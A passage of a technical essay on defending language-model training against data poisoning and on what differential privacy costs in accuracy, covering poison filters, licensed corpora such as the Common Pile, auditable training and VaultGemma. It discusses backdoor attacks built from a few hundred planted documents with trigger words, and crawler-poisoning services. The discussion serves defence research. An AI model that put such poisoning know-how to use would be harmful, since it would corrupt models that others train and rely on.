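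| Filter | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples removed from poisoned data | Clean examples removed from clean data | Average accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 63.1% |
| CUBE | 98–100% | 9–48% | 9–43% | 61.2% |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | About 0% | 4–48% | 62.4% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 0–10% | 0.1–11% | 63.0% |

Each of the three filters cut the attacks' success rate on questions with the trigger from between 50% and 99.5% to at most 0.3%. Even GraCeFul, which missed about a tenth of the poison in one dataset, left too little for the backdoor to work.

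GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples from poisoned datasets, but it discarded 48% of one dataset that contained no poison. Its clustering probably splits varied data into groups whether or not one of them is poisoned. Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all published defences for being tested only on backdoored models, which hides such errors.

All four attacks also taught the same short response hundreds of times, which makes them relatively easy to find. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their filter in pretraining. It wrongly removed 0.58% of the examples in one clean dataset, and at that rate it would remove about 22 million honest documents from a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix.

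Model judges read each example and decide whether it looks manipulated. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. Without being told about the attack, the judge caught every poisoned example. It also flagged 6% of the unpoisoned examples, which were objectionable for different reasons, and 7.8% of a clean dataset. A filter that compares word frequencies with those of a reference dataset also caught every poisoned example. It flagged none of the unpoisoned examples alongside them, but 3.6% of the clean dataset. On a different poisoned dataset, the word filter caught nothing, while a judge given a full description of the attack caught every poisoned example. In February 2026, the same researchers reported that some poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

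Judges can also flag manipulation where there is none. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model flagged about 4% of a set of emails from the US energy company Enron as possible attempts to deceive a language model, although Enron's employees wrote the emails about two decades before ChatGPT was released.

Language models used as judges do poorly on errors that take expertise to spot. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of a public service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers. Three researchers checked 322 documents and found false facts, broken logic or misused software functions in 68% of them. Six language models judged the same documents by the same criteria. Their agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while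 the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. A widely used set of quality filters for code kept 93.6% of the service's code, almost the same as the 95.0% it kept of unfiltered code from GitHub.

### Provenance, repetition and trusted samples

But developers can often see where an example came from, so they don't have to judge it in isolation. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three known anti-AI tools in Common Crawl by searching for the tools' web addresses. A developer can delete such pages without reading them, as the makers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, and lose almost no honest text.

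Filtering data by source works only for sources that someone has already exposed. Site owners can serve faulty text to crawlers from their own addresses, and attackers can plant comments on honest pages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call traceable sources a critical condition for security, but an address shows who published a text without showing whether they meant to deceive.

Repetition is a more general clue. An attack that needs 250 documents has to repeat something, so Feldman's case for keeping single examples doesn't apply to it. But honest subjects repeat on this scale too. If the 3.87 billion documents in Dolma 3 Mix were spread over an equal number of subjects according to Zipf's law, about a million subjects would have between 125 and 500 documents each. A developer needs another sign to pick out a planted group among them, such as an odd trigger word or a response that no honest writer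 would teach, like gibberish. A preference for one company's products wouldn't stand out in this way, because honest writers could teach it too.

A developer with a small trusted sample can test suspicious examples directly by removing them, retraining the model and checking whether accuracy on the sample falls. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) uses this test to protect small groups, removing suspicious examples from one subgroup at a time and checking each retrained model on clean data. In principle, the test can separate useful memorised examples from false ones, which look alike in training, because only the useful ones improve predictions about other examples on the same subject.

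This works only if the sample includes the subject. If a subject accounts for one example in 50,000, a trusted sample of 5,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing it. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 150,000 trusted examples. When the subject is missing from the sample, deleting every honest example about it leaves the measured accuracy unchanged, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the filter did not reduce accuracy.

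## Training only on trusted sources

A developer who can't reliably pick out planted documents can instead choose which sources to train on. Sources that few people can alter should contain less manipulated text, but they also provide less text overall. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that limiting large models to quality datasets would greatly harm performance. They put English Wikipedia at about four billion words and all books together at about ten trillion, with many of the books outdated or biased. In a decade, a billion people typing 300 words a day would write a hundred times as many words as those books contain.

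### More data or less corruption

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, analysed this choice for a simple task, estimating an average. An adversary may replace data point i with probability λᵢ, its corruption rate. The trainer knows the rates but not which points the adversary replaced. Every point lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, and N(t) is the number of points with a corruption rate of at most t. The best squared error that any method can guarantee is then, up to a constant factor,

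min over t of [ 1/N(t) + t² ]

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which falls as the trainer admits more points. The second is the harm the adversary can do by replacing a share t of the points, which moves their average by a distance proportional to t. Raising t brings in both more data and more corruption.

Suppose the trainer has 10,000 points with a corruption rate of 0.2 and a few cleaner ones with a rate of 0.01.

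| Cleaner points | Error from the cleaner points alone | Error from all the points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/100 + 0.01² = 0.0101 | 1/10,100 + 0.2² = 0.0401 |
| 10 | 1/10 + 0.01² = 0.1001 | 1/10,010 + 0.2² = 0.0401 |

The trainer should discard the other 10,000 points if there are 100 cleaner ones, but use everything if there are only ten. The two options are equally good at about 25 cleaner points, but the formula leaves out constant factors, so it can't reliably show which option is better near that number.

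Chaudhuri and colleagues state in a corollary that extra data doesn't help beyond some level of corruption. In the first case, another million points with a corruption rate of 0.2 would change nothing, because 0.2² is already 0.04. Their proof uses an argument similar to this one about coins. Suppose a coin lands heads either 45% or 55% of the time, and the trainer must find out which. An adversary who can replace 9.1% of the flips can make either coin look fair, by adding heads to the 45% coin or tails to the 55% coin. Flips corrupted at that rate or higher don't help the trainer tell the coins apart, however many there are.

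The cut-off depends on how much clean data the trainer has. A trainer with very few clean flips can only distinguish coins with very different biases, such as 20% and 80%, and fairly corrupt flips still help with that.

The trainer needs only rough estimates of the corruption rates, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest basing these estimates on past performance. That works for a faulty temperature sensor, but a manipulative website can publish accurate articles until developers trust it.

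### Why the formula is a guide and not a law

Taken literally, the formula implies that developers should discard most of the web. Training on a million documents with a corruption rate of 0.1% gives an error of 0.000002, while training on a billion documents with a corruption rate of 1% gives an error of 0.0001, which is 50 times as large.

Language models differ from this setting in ways that mostly favour using more data. The formula assumes that all clean points estimate the same average, so one clean source can replace another. But a language model can't learn from a medical archive what it would have learned from cooking blogs, however much of the archive the developer adds.

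A model also estimates far more than a single number. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues can guarantee an error proportional to d/N(t) + t². With d = 1,000, the break-even point in the example rises from about 25 cleaner points to about 11,600. The best achievable error may be much lower than this guarantee, because the proven lower bound on the error is smaller by a factor of √d, which is about 32,000 for a billion dimensions.

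Corrupt data can be useful in ways the formula doesn't account for. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite earlier methods that combined a small trusted sample with a large, mostly corrupt one. The error of those methods doesn't grow with d, whereas the error bound from discarding the corrupt data does. Trusted text might therefore be more useful for extracting information from untrusted text than for replacing it.

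The formula also describes error in an overall average, which a backdoor barely affects. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 planted ones are a corruption rate of 0.000025%, and t² is negligible. To assess the risk of a backdoor, a developer needs to know whether an attacker can get a few hundred documents into a source.

### What models achieve on restricted corpora

The largest tests of restricted training data come from researchers concerned about copyright, not poisoning. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that are in the public domain or carry an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the work. The sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, wikis, code and question-and-answer sites. The team trained two models called Comma on a filtered version. The table compares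 them with other models of about 7 billion parameters that were trained on the same number of tokens of mostly unlicensed text. The averages without coding are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | Average without the two coding tests | HellaSwag | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 58.9% | 62.6% | 36.5% |
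| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 27.6% |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3% | 59.7% | 77.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 59.9% | 76.2% | 19.9% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 62.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 43.1% |

The Comma models match their rivals overall, but only because strong coding scores offset a deficit of one to two points elsewhere. The largest deficit is on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

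These rivals date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. For a smaller but fairer comparison with newer data, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Comma data averaged 40.8%, compared with 36.2% to 37.6% for three earlier openly licensed collections and 43.7% for FineWeb, the filtered web dataset. Comma and FineWeb were about equal on science and general knowledge, but FineWeb led by eight points on HellaSwag.

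At equal size and training, restricting the sources lowers the average score by a few points, much less than El-Mhamdi and colleagues' warning suggests. But a comparison at equal training doesn't show how little text is available. The filtered data comes to about 460 billion tokens at the team's own ratio of gigabytes to tokens. Training repeated most sources up to six times for the one-trillion-token model, and some up to 16 times for the two-trillion-token model. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. The gap doesn't measure the quality of the data, because Qwen3 8B trained on far more tokens, but a developer would have to repeat the Comma data almost 80 times to train for as long.

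The supply of openly licensed text is growing, since about half of the Common Pile was written or released after 2019. The supply is smaller in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed collection in German, which has 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 8 billion parameters.

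Newer work has narrowed the gap with web data by adding different kinds of text. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) combined openly licensed and government text with worked problems and instructions, many of them written by language models. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each dataset. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the model trained on MixtureVitae scored higher than those trained on the Comma data and on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages. It came close to the model trained on DCLM, another filtered web dataset, but scored below the one trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, the best of the web datasets.

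The gain in mathematics was much larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the MixtureVitae model scored 53%, compared with 6% for Comma and 2% for DCLM. In a shorter experiment, removing the instructions and mathematics from MixtureVitae cut the score from 47% to 3%. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the type of text. It is weak evidence about the effect of licensing, because a developer could add the same material to a web corpus.

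Text from other models also brings in those models' problems. Nguyen and colleagues required the generating models to have a permissive licence, but a permissively licensed model may itself have trained on the open web. TinyComma, a smaller model trained only on the Common Pile, avoids this. It has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 billion tokens. In the tests reported in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), it scored best among the open models of its size, but lower than the 7-billion-parameter Comma.

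These comparisons measured how much accuracy models lose when they train only on trusted sources. None tested how easily an outsider could poison the models, so they don't show how much security the restriction adds.

### A licence is not evidence of honesty

An open licence gives permission to use a text but does not show that the text is true. Kandpal and colleagues checked sources carefully, but they were looking for "license laundering", in which someone republishes another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. They left out several large collections for this reason. For web pages, they searched for Creative Commons licences and then manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text. As a side effect, that check would keep out most newly created propaganda sites.

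Other licence filters are easier to pass. Nguyen and colleagues accepted some web pages because the pages contained a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrase such as "all rights reserved". Any site owner can easily add the first phrase, and a propagandist who wants wide distribution has good reason to do so.

The Common Pile's 20 news sources include Tasnim, an Iranian news agency. Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, describes Tasnim as affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Tasnim passed a strict licence check, but that check was never meant to assess its independence. The reported affiliation doesn't show that any given article is false, and the 20 sources together supply only 0.04% of the training tokens.

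Openly licensed text also comes largely from sites where strangers can post. Question-and-answer sites, wikis, chat logs and public code repositories supply about 43% of the tokens in Comma's main training mix. An attacker who could use Wikipedia or GitHub to plant text in a web-trained model's data could do the same to Comma's. The corpus excludes most of the web, but it is far from the certified data El-Mhamdi and colleagues have in mind, so Comma's results can't show how well a model would perform if it were trained only on text from vetted writers.

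### Verifying contributors

A stricter approach is to verify contributors' identities, mainly to stop one person from posing as many. Suppose 990 honest people and ten manipulators contribute, and each manipulator runs 100 accounts. Manipulators then hold 1,000 of 1,990 accounts, or just over half, and no training rule can guarantee anything. If each person can have only one account, their share falls to 1%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

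Identity checks don't stop a real person from lying, selling access to an account or losing it to a hacker. They also exclude people who write anonymously for good reason, people without accepted documents, and most existing text, whose authors nobody can verify. The checks create a privacy risk too, because someone must hold records that link writers' real names to everything they wrote. A third party could issue credentials that prove a person is unique without revealing a name, but the trainer would then have to trust the issuer.

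The restricted corpora offer little evidence on how well such checks would work. Kandpal and colleagues vetted publishers, not individual authors. The closest they came to vetting individuals was hand-picking over 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original speech under an open licence. Transcripts of 470,000 hours of video from these channels made up only 0.5% of the training tokens, which suggests that a developer relying on hand-picked contributors alone would lose most of its coverage.

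### Signatures, snapshots and audited training

A publisher can sign a text cryptographically, which lets anyone confirm that it came from the holder of the publisher's key and has not changed since. A dataset maintainer can instead store a snapshot, a fixed copy with a published hash. Both methods protect against changes made to pages after collection, including changes by someone who buys a lapsed domain. Neither removes poison already present when the publisher signed the text or the maintainer copied it.

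Snapshots limit coverage because they can include only text that the maintainer is allowed to keep and share. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that legal and storage limits lead some developers to publish lists of web addresses instead of copies. Owners of proprietary text seldom agree to its publication, and lawsuits have made developers more cautious about releasing data. Published snapshots also reduce privacy because anyone can search them for personal information. Publishing the filtering code with the data can help attackers write text that passes the filters.

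A signed dataset doesn't prove that a developer trained on it. Normally nobody can check by repeating the training, because computers round numbers slightly differently and the differences accumulate. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published a hash for each of its 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result, so undisclosed data in that step would cause a mismatch.

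The protection this gives depends on how many steps people check. Suppose a dishonest employee slipped 250 undisclosed documents into training, each in a different step. Auditors who replayed a random 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If all the documents were in one step, the chance would be 1%, although Souly and colleagues found that poisoning is less effective when the documents are concentrated in a few batches.

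Auditable training used about five times as much computation as optimised standard software. To avoid an even larger slowdown, the team stored many numbers at low precision. The model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a standard version trained on the same data, so its perplexity was about 22% higher. Zingg and colleagues describe an alternative in which training runs inside a sealed part of the processor and the chip maker vouches for the result. So far, researchers have shown this to be viable only for small models and fine-tuning. It also requires users to trust the chip maker instead of the developer.

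These methods address dishonest developers and employees more than outsiders who poison the data. About 80% of OPEN-1B's training data came from the web, and Donaghy and colleagues relied on the original datasets' quality filters. A perfect audit would confirm that the model trained on exactly those pages, including any that an attacker had planted. Zingg and colleagues point out that even if someone found a backdoor in the published data, it would be hard to prove whether the developer or an outsider had put it there.

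### Limits on each source

A developer can also cap how many documents or tokens one source supplies. This works best against attacks that depend on volume. A cap of 1,000 documents per site would exclude 99.9% of the articles on a propaganda site with a million of them, though an owner of 200 such sites could still supply 200,000 documents. The cap does little against a backdoor that needs 250 documents, since even a limit of 100 per site would only force the attacker to use three sites.

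Caps reduce coverage most where one honest source holds most of the text on a subject. A cap on Wikipedia would treat its many thousands of editors as one contributor. Capping each editor would avoid that but would require the identity checks described above, with the same loss of privacy.

Developers already weight sources, but usually to improve accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They also assumed that the small sources were high quality. The table shows how this weighting changed the influence of four sources.

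| Source | Share of filtered text | Times repeated | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 36.0% | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 4.9% | 6 | 13.5% |
| Wikimedia (including Wikipedia) | 3.1% | 6 | 8.6% |
| GitHub discussions | 2.2% | 6 | 6.1% |

The weights reduced the share of patents, which outsiders can't easily alter, and raised the share of text from sites where anyone can post. Such sites make up about 25% of the filtered text but 43% of the training tokens. If training on a repeated document had as much effect as training on a new one, 42 planted documents used six times each would count as 252, more than the 250 in Souly's experiments.

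A developer who wanted security could instead give less weight to sources that are easy to alter. The Comma results give some idea of how much accuracy this could lose, because the team chose to repeat these sources most. Stack Exchange, Wikimedia and public code also make up almost half of the final stage of training, which Kandpal and colleagues reserved for their best text.

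## What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Honest text from a trusted source can still contain private details, and a model that memorises rare examples may reproduce them. Differential privacy limits this risk, but it requires the developer to cap each example's influence and add random noise, both of which lower accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the loss is too great for a very large model to be both private and accurate.

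### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which dates from 2016. Each training step has six parts.

1. Draw a random batch. Each of the n training examples enters it with probability B/n, so the batch contains about B examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip every gradient at a cap c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and divide by B.
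5. Add random noise to each of the d numbers in this average. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σc/B, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Update the model with the noisy average, and charge the step to the privacy budget.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most c. The noise added to that sum has a standard deviation of σc, which makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch. Drawing batches at random also helps, because an outsider doesn't know which steps used the example. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much all the steps together could reveal. Developers usually choose ε, δ and the number of steps in advance, and the accountant calculates how large σ must be.

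For K steps, the noise in each average must be roughly proportional to

c · √(K · log(1/δ)) / (nε)

according to Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* By this formula, doubling the number of training examples halves the noise, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles it.

Clipping causes an error that can recur at every step, whereas noise partly cancels out over many steps. In an example from the same paper, three training examples have gradients of 4, −1 and −1, which average 0.67. Capping their size at 1 changes them to 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Gaponov and colleagues prove that clipping mostly shortens the average gradient, and that the remaining error in its direction is small when the examples' gradients are close together. Heterogeneity therefore makes private training less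 accurate, as it does robust training.

### Why larger batches help

Because the noise affects all d parameters, its total length is about σc√d/B. For a given σ, a larger batch size B therefore makes the noise smaller. The table shows the effect in a small language model that Gaponov and colleagues trained with ε = 8. The model had 30 million parameters and was trained on each of 586,000 text sequences about once. The losses are for Adam, a common training method.

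| Batch size B | Steps | Noise multiplier σ | Length of noise, as a multiple of c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4,578 | 0.40 | 17.0 | 6.87 |
| 1,024 | 572 | 0.46 | 2.4 | 6.33 |
| 4,096 | 143 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 16,384 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 7.13 |

With a batch of 128, the noise is 17 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. With a batch of 16,384, the noise is only a fifth as long as that gradient, but there are only 36 training steps. The best compromise was a batch of 1,024. Without differential privacy, the same method reached a loss of 3.99 with a batch of 128, so privacy raised perplexity at least tenfold.

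A developer who wants both large batches and many steps needs more text or more passes over the same text, and either takes more computing.

### Whether accuracy requires more contributors than parameters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument on a limit for private averaging. Suppose n contributors each supply a vector of d numbers with length at most Δ. For every (ε, δ)-private method there is some set of vectors on which

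expected squared error ≥ C · s(ε, δ) · dΔ² / (n² · (log 2d)⁴)

where C is a constant and s(ε, δ) is a factor that grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as privacy gets stricter. The researchers again assume that Δ grows as √d, which makes the squared error about d²/n² if the other factors are ignored. They conclude that accuracy requires n to be far larger than d, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

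That conclusion depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. Relative to Δ, the error is about √d/n, so n needs to be well above √d, which is a million for a trillion parameters. The table compares the two measures for a model of that size, leaving out the same factors.

| Contributors n | Error if Δ = √d | Error as a share of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 100% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.1% |
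| 1 trillion | 1 | 0.0001% |

The logarithm in the formula lowers the proven minimum error by a factor of about 800 at this size. But the usual method of adding noise has roughly the error shown in the table, so the table is a better guide to what developers can achieve now.

As with robust averaging, the relative measure fits training better, because a trainer can make up for longer gradients by taking smaller steps.

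But the average gradient can be much shorter than Δ. If it has length rΔ, then n must be well above √d/r. With a trillion parameters, this threshold is a million contributors when they all agree (r = 1) and 100 million when r = 0.01. It reaches a trillion, the figure El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim, only if the gradients cancel so much that r is one millionth. Their condition is therefore too strict for much of training, but it becomes more realistic as the model approaches its optimum and the average gradient shrinks.

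The condition does fit local privacy, where each of the n contributors adds noise separately. Averaging shortens this noise only by a factor of √n, which leaves an error relative to Δ of about √(d/n). This method therefore needs n to be well above d even when all contributors agree.

For central privacy, Gaponov and colleagues prove a guarantee for full training runs that depends on √d/(nε), plus an error from clipping. Their language model had about 50 parameters (d) for every training sequence (n). It still reached a loss of 6.33, better than the 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly among its 50,304 possible tokens, but it was far worse than a model trained without privacy. The experiment shows that private training is possible with fewer examples than parameters, but it doesn't show that such training can be accurate.

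### Scaling laws for private models

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how privacy changes the best use of computing power. They trained BERT models of up to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, with 18 levels of noise and with none. From these runs they estimated the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size, number of steps, dataset size and ε. They assumed that each person contributes one text sequence.

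The best model for private training is typically at least ten times smaller than the best one for ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of about ten billion. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. Even when the guarantee was loosened to ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone checking whether a text was in the training data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more like it did at ε = 1 than without privacy.

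More computing helps only up to a point. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving much beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Going further requires more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best way to train a private model with a billion parameters would use text from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Without privacy, earlier scaling laws suggest a model of about 20 billion parameters trained on two billion examples.

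Both private models have about one parameter per person. That is closer to El-Mhamdi and colleagues' condition than a threshold of √d would suggest. Two cases with different values of ε don't establish a rule, and they show the best model size rather than the largest that can work. But if the pattern held, text from everyone on Earth would suit a private model with only several billion parameters.

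The estimates come from small models of an older type. The team also trained every model with a batch size of 1,024 and inferred results for larger batches from the ratio of noise to batch size. Google has since tested a revised version of these scaling laws on a larger model.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start, using the data mixture of its earlier Gemma 2 models. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The final loss was within 1% of the predicted value.

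The training run shows how much a large batch can reduce noise. With about 518,000 sequences per batch and σ = 0.614, the length of the noise vector was about 4% of the clipping cap. With a batch of 1,024 and the same σ, it would have been 19 times the cap. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter.

The report compares VaultGemma with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model trained without differential privacy.

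| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
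| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma averages 43.5% over the seven tests, compared with 58.0% for Gemma 3. The gap is three points on SocialIQA but almost 29 on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of individual facts. Google describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, although GPT-2 scored higher than VaultGemma on three of the six tests they share. GPT-2 even beat Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge, so the testing conditions may have differed.

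Part of the gap between Gemma 3 and VaultGemma comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training method rather than from privacy. The report includes no model that matches VaultGemma in everything except privacy.

To test memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when the team allowed differences of up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some training text.

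VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy. In a June Google talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) used it as the main example of private training at production scale.

### One sequence, one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence, which may be part of a long document or several short ones packed together. Ignoring δ, one sequence can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. But Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies, the simplest bound on this factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, although more careful calculations give lower bounds.

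One person's writing may fill hundreds of sequences. To protect a person, the trainer has to combine all of that person's text into one contribution, clip it, and count people instead of sequences. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. If 100 million people had written them, n would fall 127-fold, and by the formula above, the noise would have to be 127 times as large for the same ε, clipping cap and number of steps. Web text also seldom shows reliably who wrote it. In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that protection for each user would be better where data can be clearly linked to users.

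Even protection for each person doesn't cover what other people write about them. Parents discuss their children in emails, rumours spread about celebrities, and careless employees leak company secrets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that medical data can reveal the health of relatives, because some conditions run in families. Removing one person's own data leaves the data from others in place, so a model can repeat a secret and still satisfy the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many sequences.

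The guarantee can also exclude choices that developers make before training. VaultGemma uses an older tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) that Google built without differential privacy. Researchers commonly leave the search for good training settings out of the privacy calculation, as Gaponov and colleagues did.

### Private pretraining and private fine-tuning

Many developers use differential privacy only in fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, for example, describes a 2026 project that fine-tuned a large code-completion model on private code. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised personal details in pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them. Developers could avoid this by starting from a privately pretrained model, as Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model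 card suggests for health and financial data, but fine-tuning would then start from VaultGemma's lower accuracy.

Private fine-tuning usually keeps more accuracy because the model has already learned the language and many facts. But the model may learn little from the new data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 science articles and 124 about AI that were written after the model's original training data ended. The team then had the model write articles on those subjects and used another language model to check what share of the claims the real articles supported.

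| Subject | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without privacy | Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | Fine-tuned with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.9% | 37.7% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Science | 52.1% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims by four to five points. Private fine-tuning raised it by at most 1.5 points, and lowered it for AI articles with ε = 8. The losses from privacy were statistically significant except for AI articles with ε = 16. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew about other subjects.

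Five graduate students also judged claims from 30 pairs of AI-written articles. In the better half of the articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The students' judgments of individual claims often differed from the automatic checker's, but both sets of results showed that privacy led to more false or unsupported claims.

Perplexity did not show this loss. On many science subjects, the private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more unsupported claims. A developer who measured clean accuracy only by perplexity could wrongly conclude that differential privacy had done no harm.

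### Which facts a private model can learn

Private pretraining has a larger effect on factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues ran the same test on VaultGemma and several models trained without privacy. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is about twice its size.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
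| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Other Wikipedia articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on science articles written after GPT-2's release, although VaultGemma had probably trained on them. It did much better than GPT-2 on articles about AI, so private pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning about recent subjects.

When these models hadn't learned a fact, they often produced a false claim instead of leaving the fact out. In the fine-tuning experiment, differential privacy made the model spread its predictions over more possible next words. The most likely words stayed in the same order for text from the original training data, but their order changed for the new articles, which may help explain the false claims.

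VaultGemma's settings allow a rough estimate of how often a fact must appear. The model processed each sequence about four times. Suppose m sequences all push the model in the same direction, each with the largest gradient that clipping allows, and the step size stays constant.

1. Their combined push over the whole run is about 4.1m · c/B.
2. The noise in that direction builds up to a standard deviation of 0.614 · √100,000 · c/B, or about 194 · c/B.
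3. A single sequence therefore pushes about 2% as hard as the noise, and it takes about 48 sequences to match it.

Each real gradient reflects all 1,024 tokens in its sequence, so a fact stated in one sentence would probably need to appear in many more than 48 sequences for the model to learn it. The model therefore cannot learn the rare subjects, some of which appear only once, that Feldman showed a model must memorise for the best accuracy.

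Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. These numbers probably don't apply to pretraining on the web, because there were only 580 invented statements per pass and a small dataset needs far more noise for the same ε.

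### Who loses the most accuracy

Differential privacy can reduce accuracy for groups who write little of the training data, much as it does for rare facts. Suppose 1% of a batch comes from speakers of one dialect, and their gradients share a component in a direction that no one else's gradients have. Averaging shrinks that component to a hundredth of its size, but the noise is as large in that direction as in any other. Clipping can shrink the component further, because models often predict unusual text badly, which produces the long gradients that clipping shortens most.

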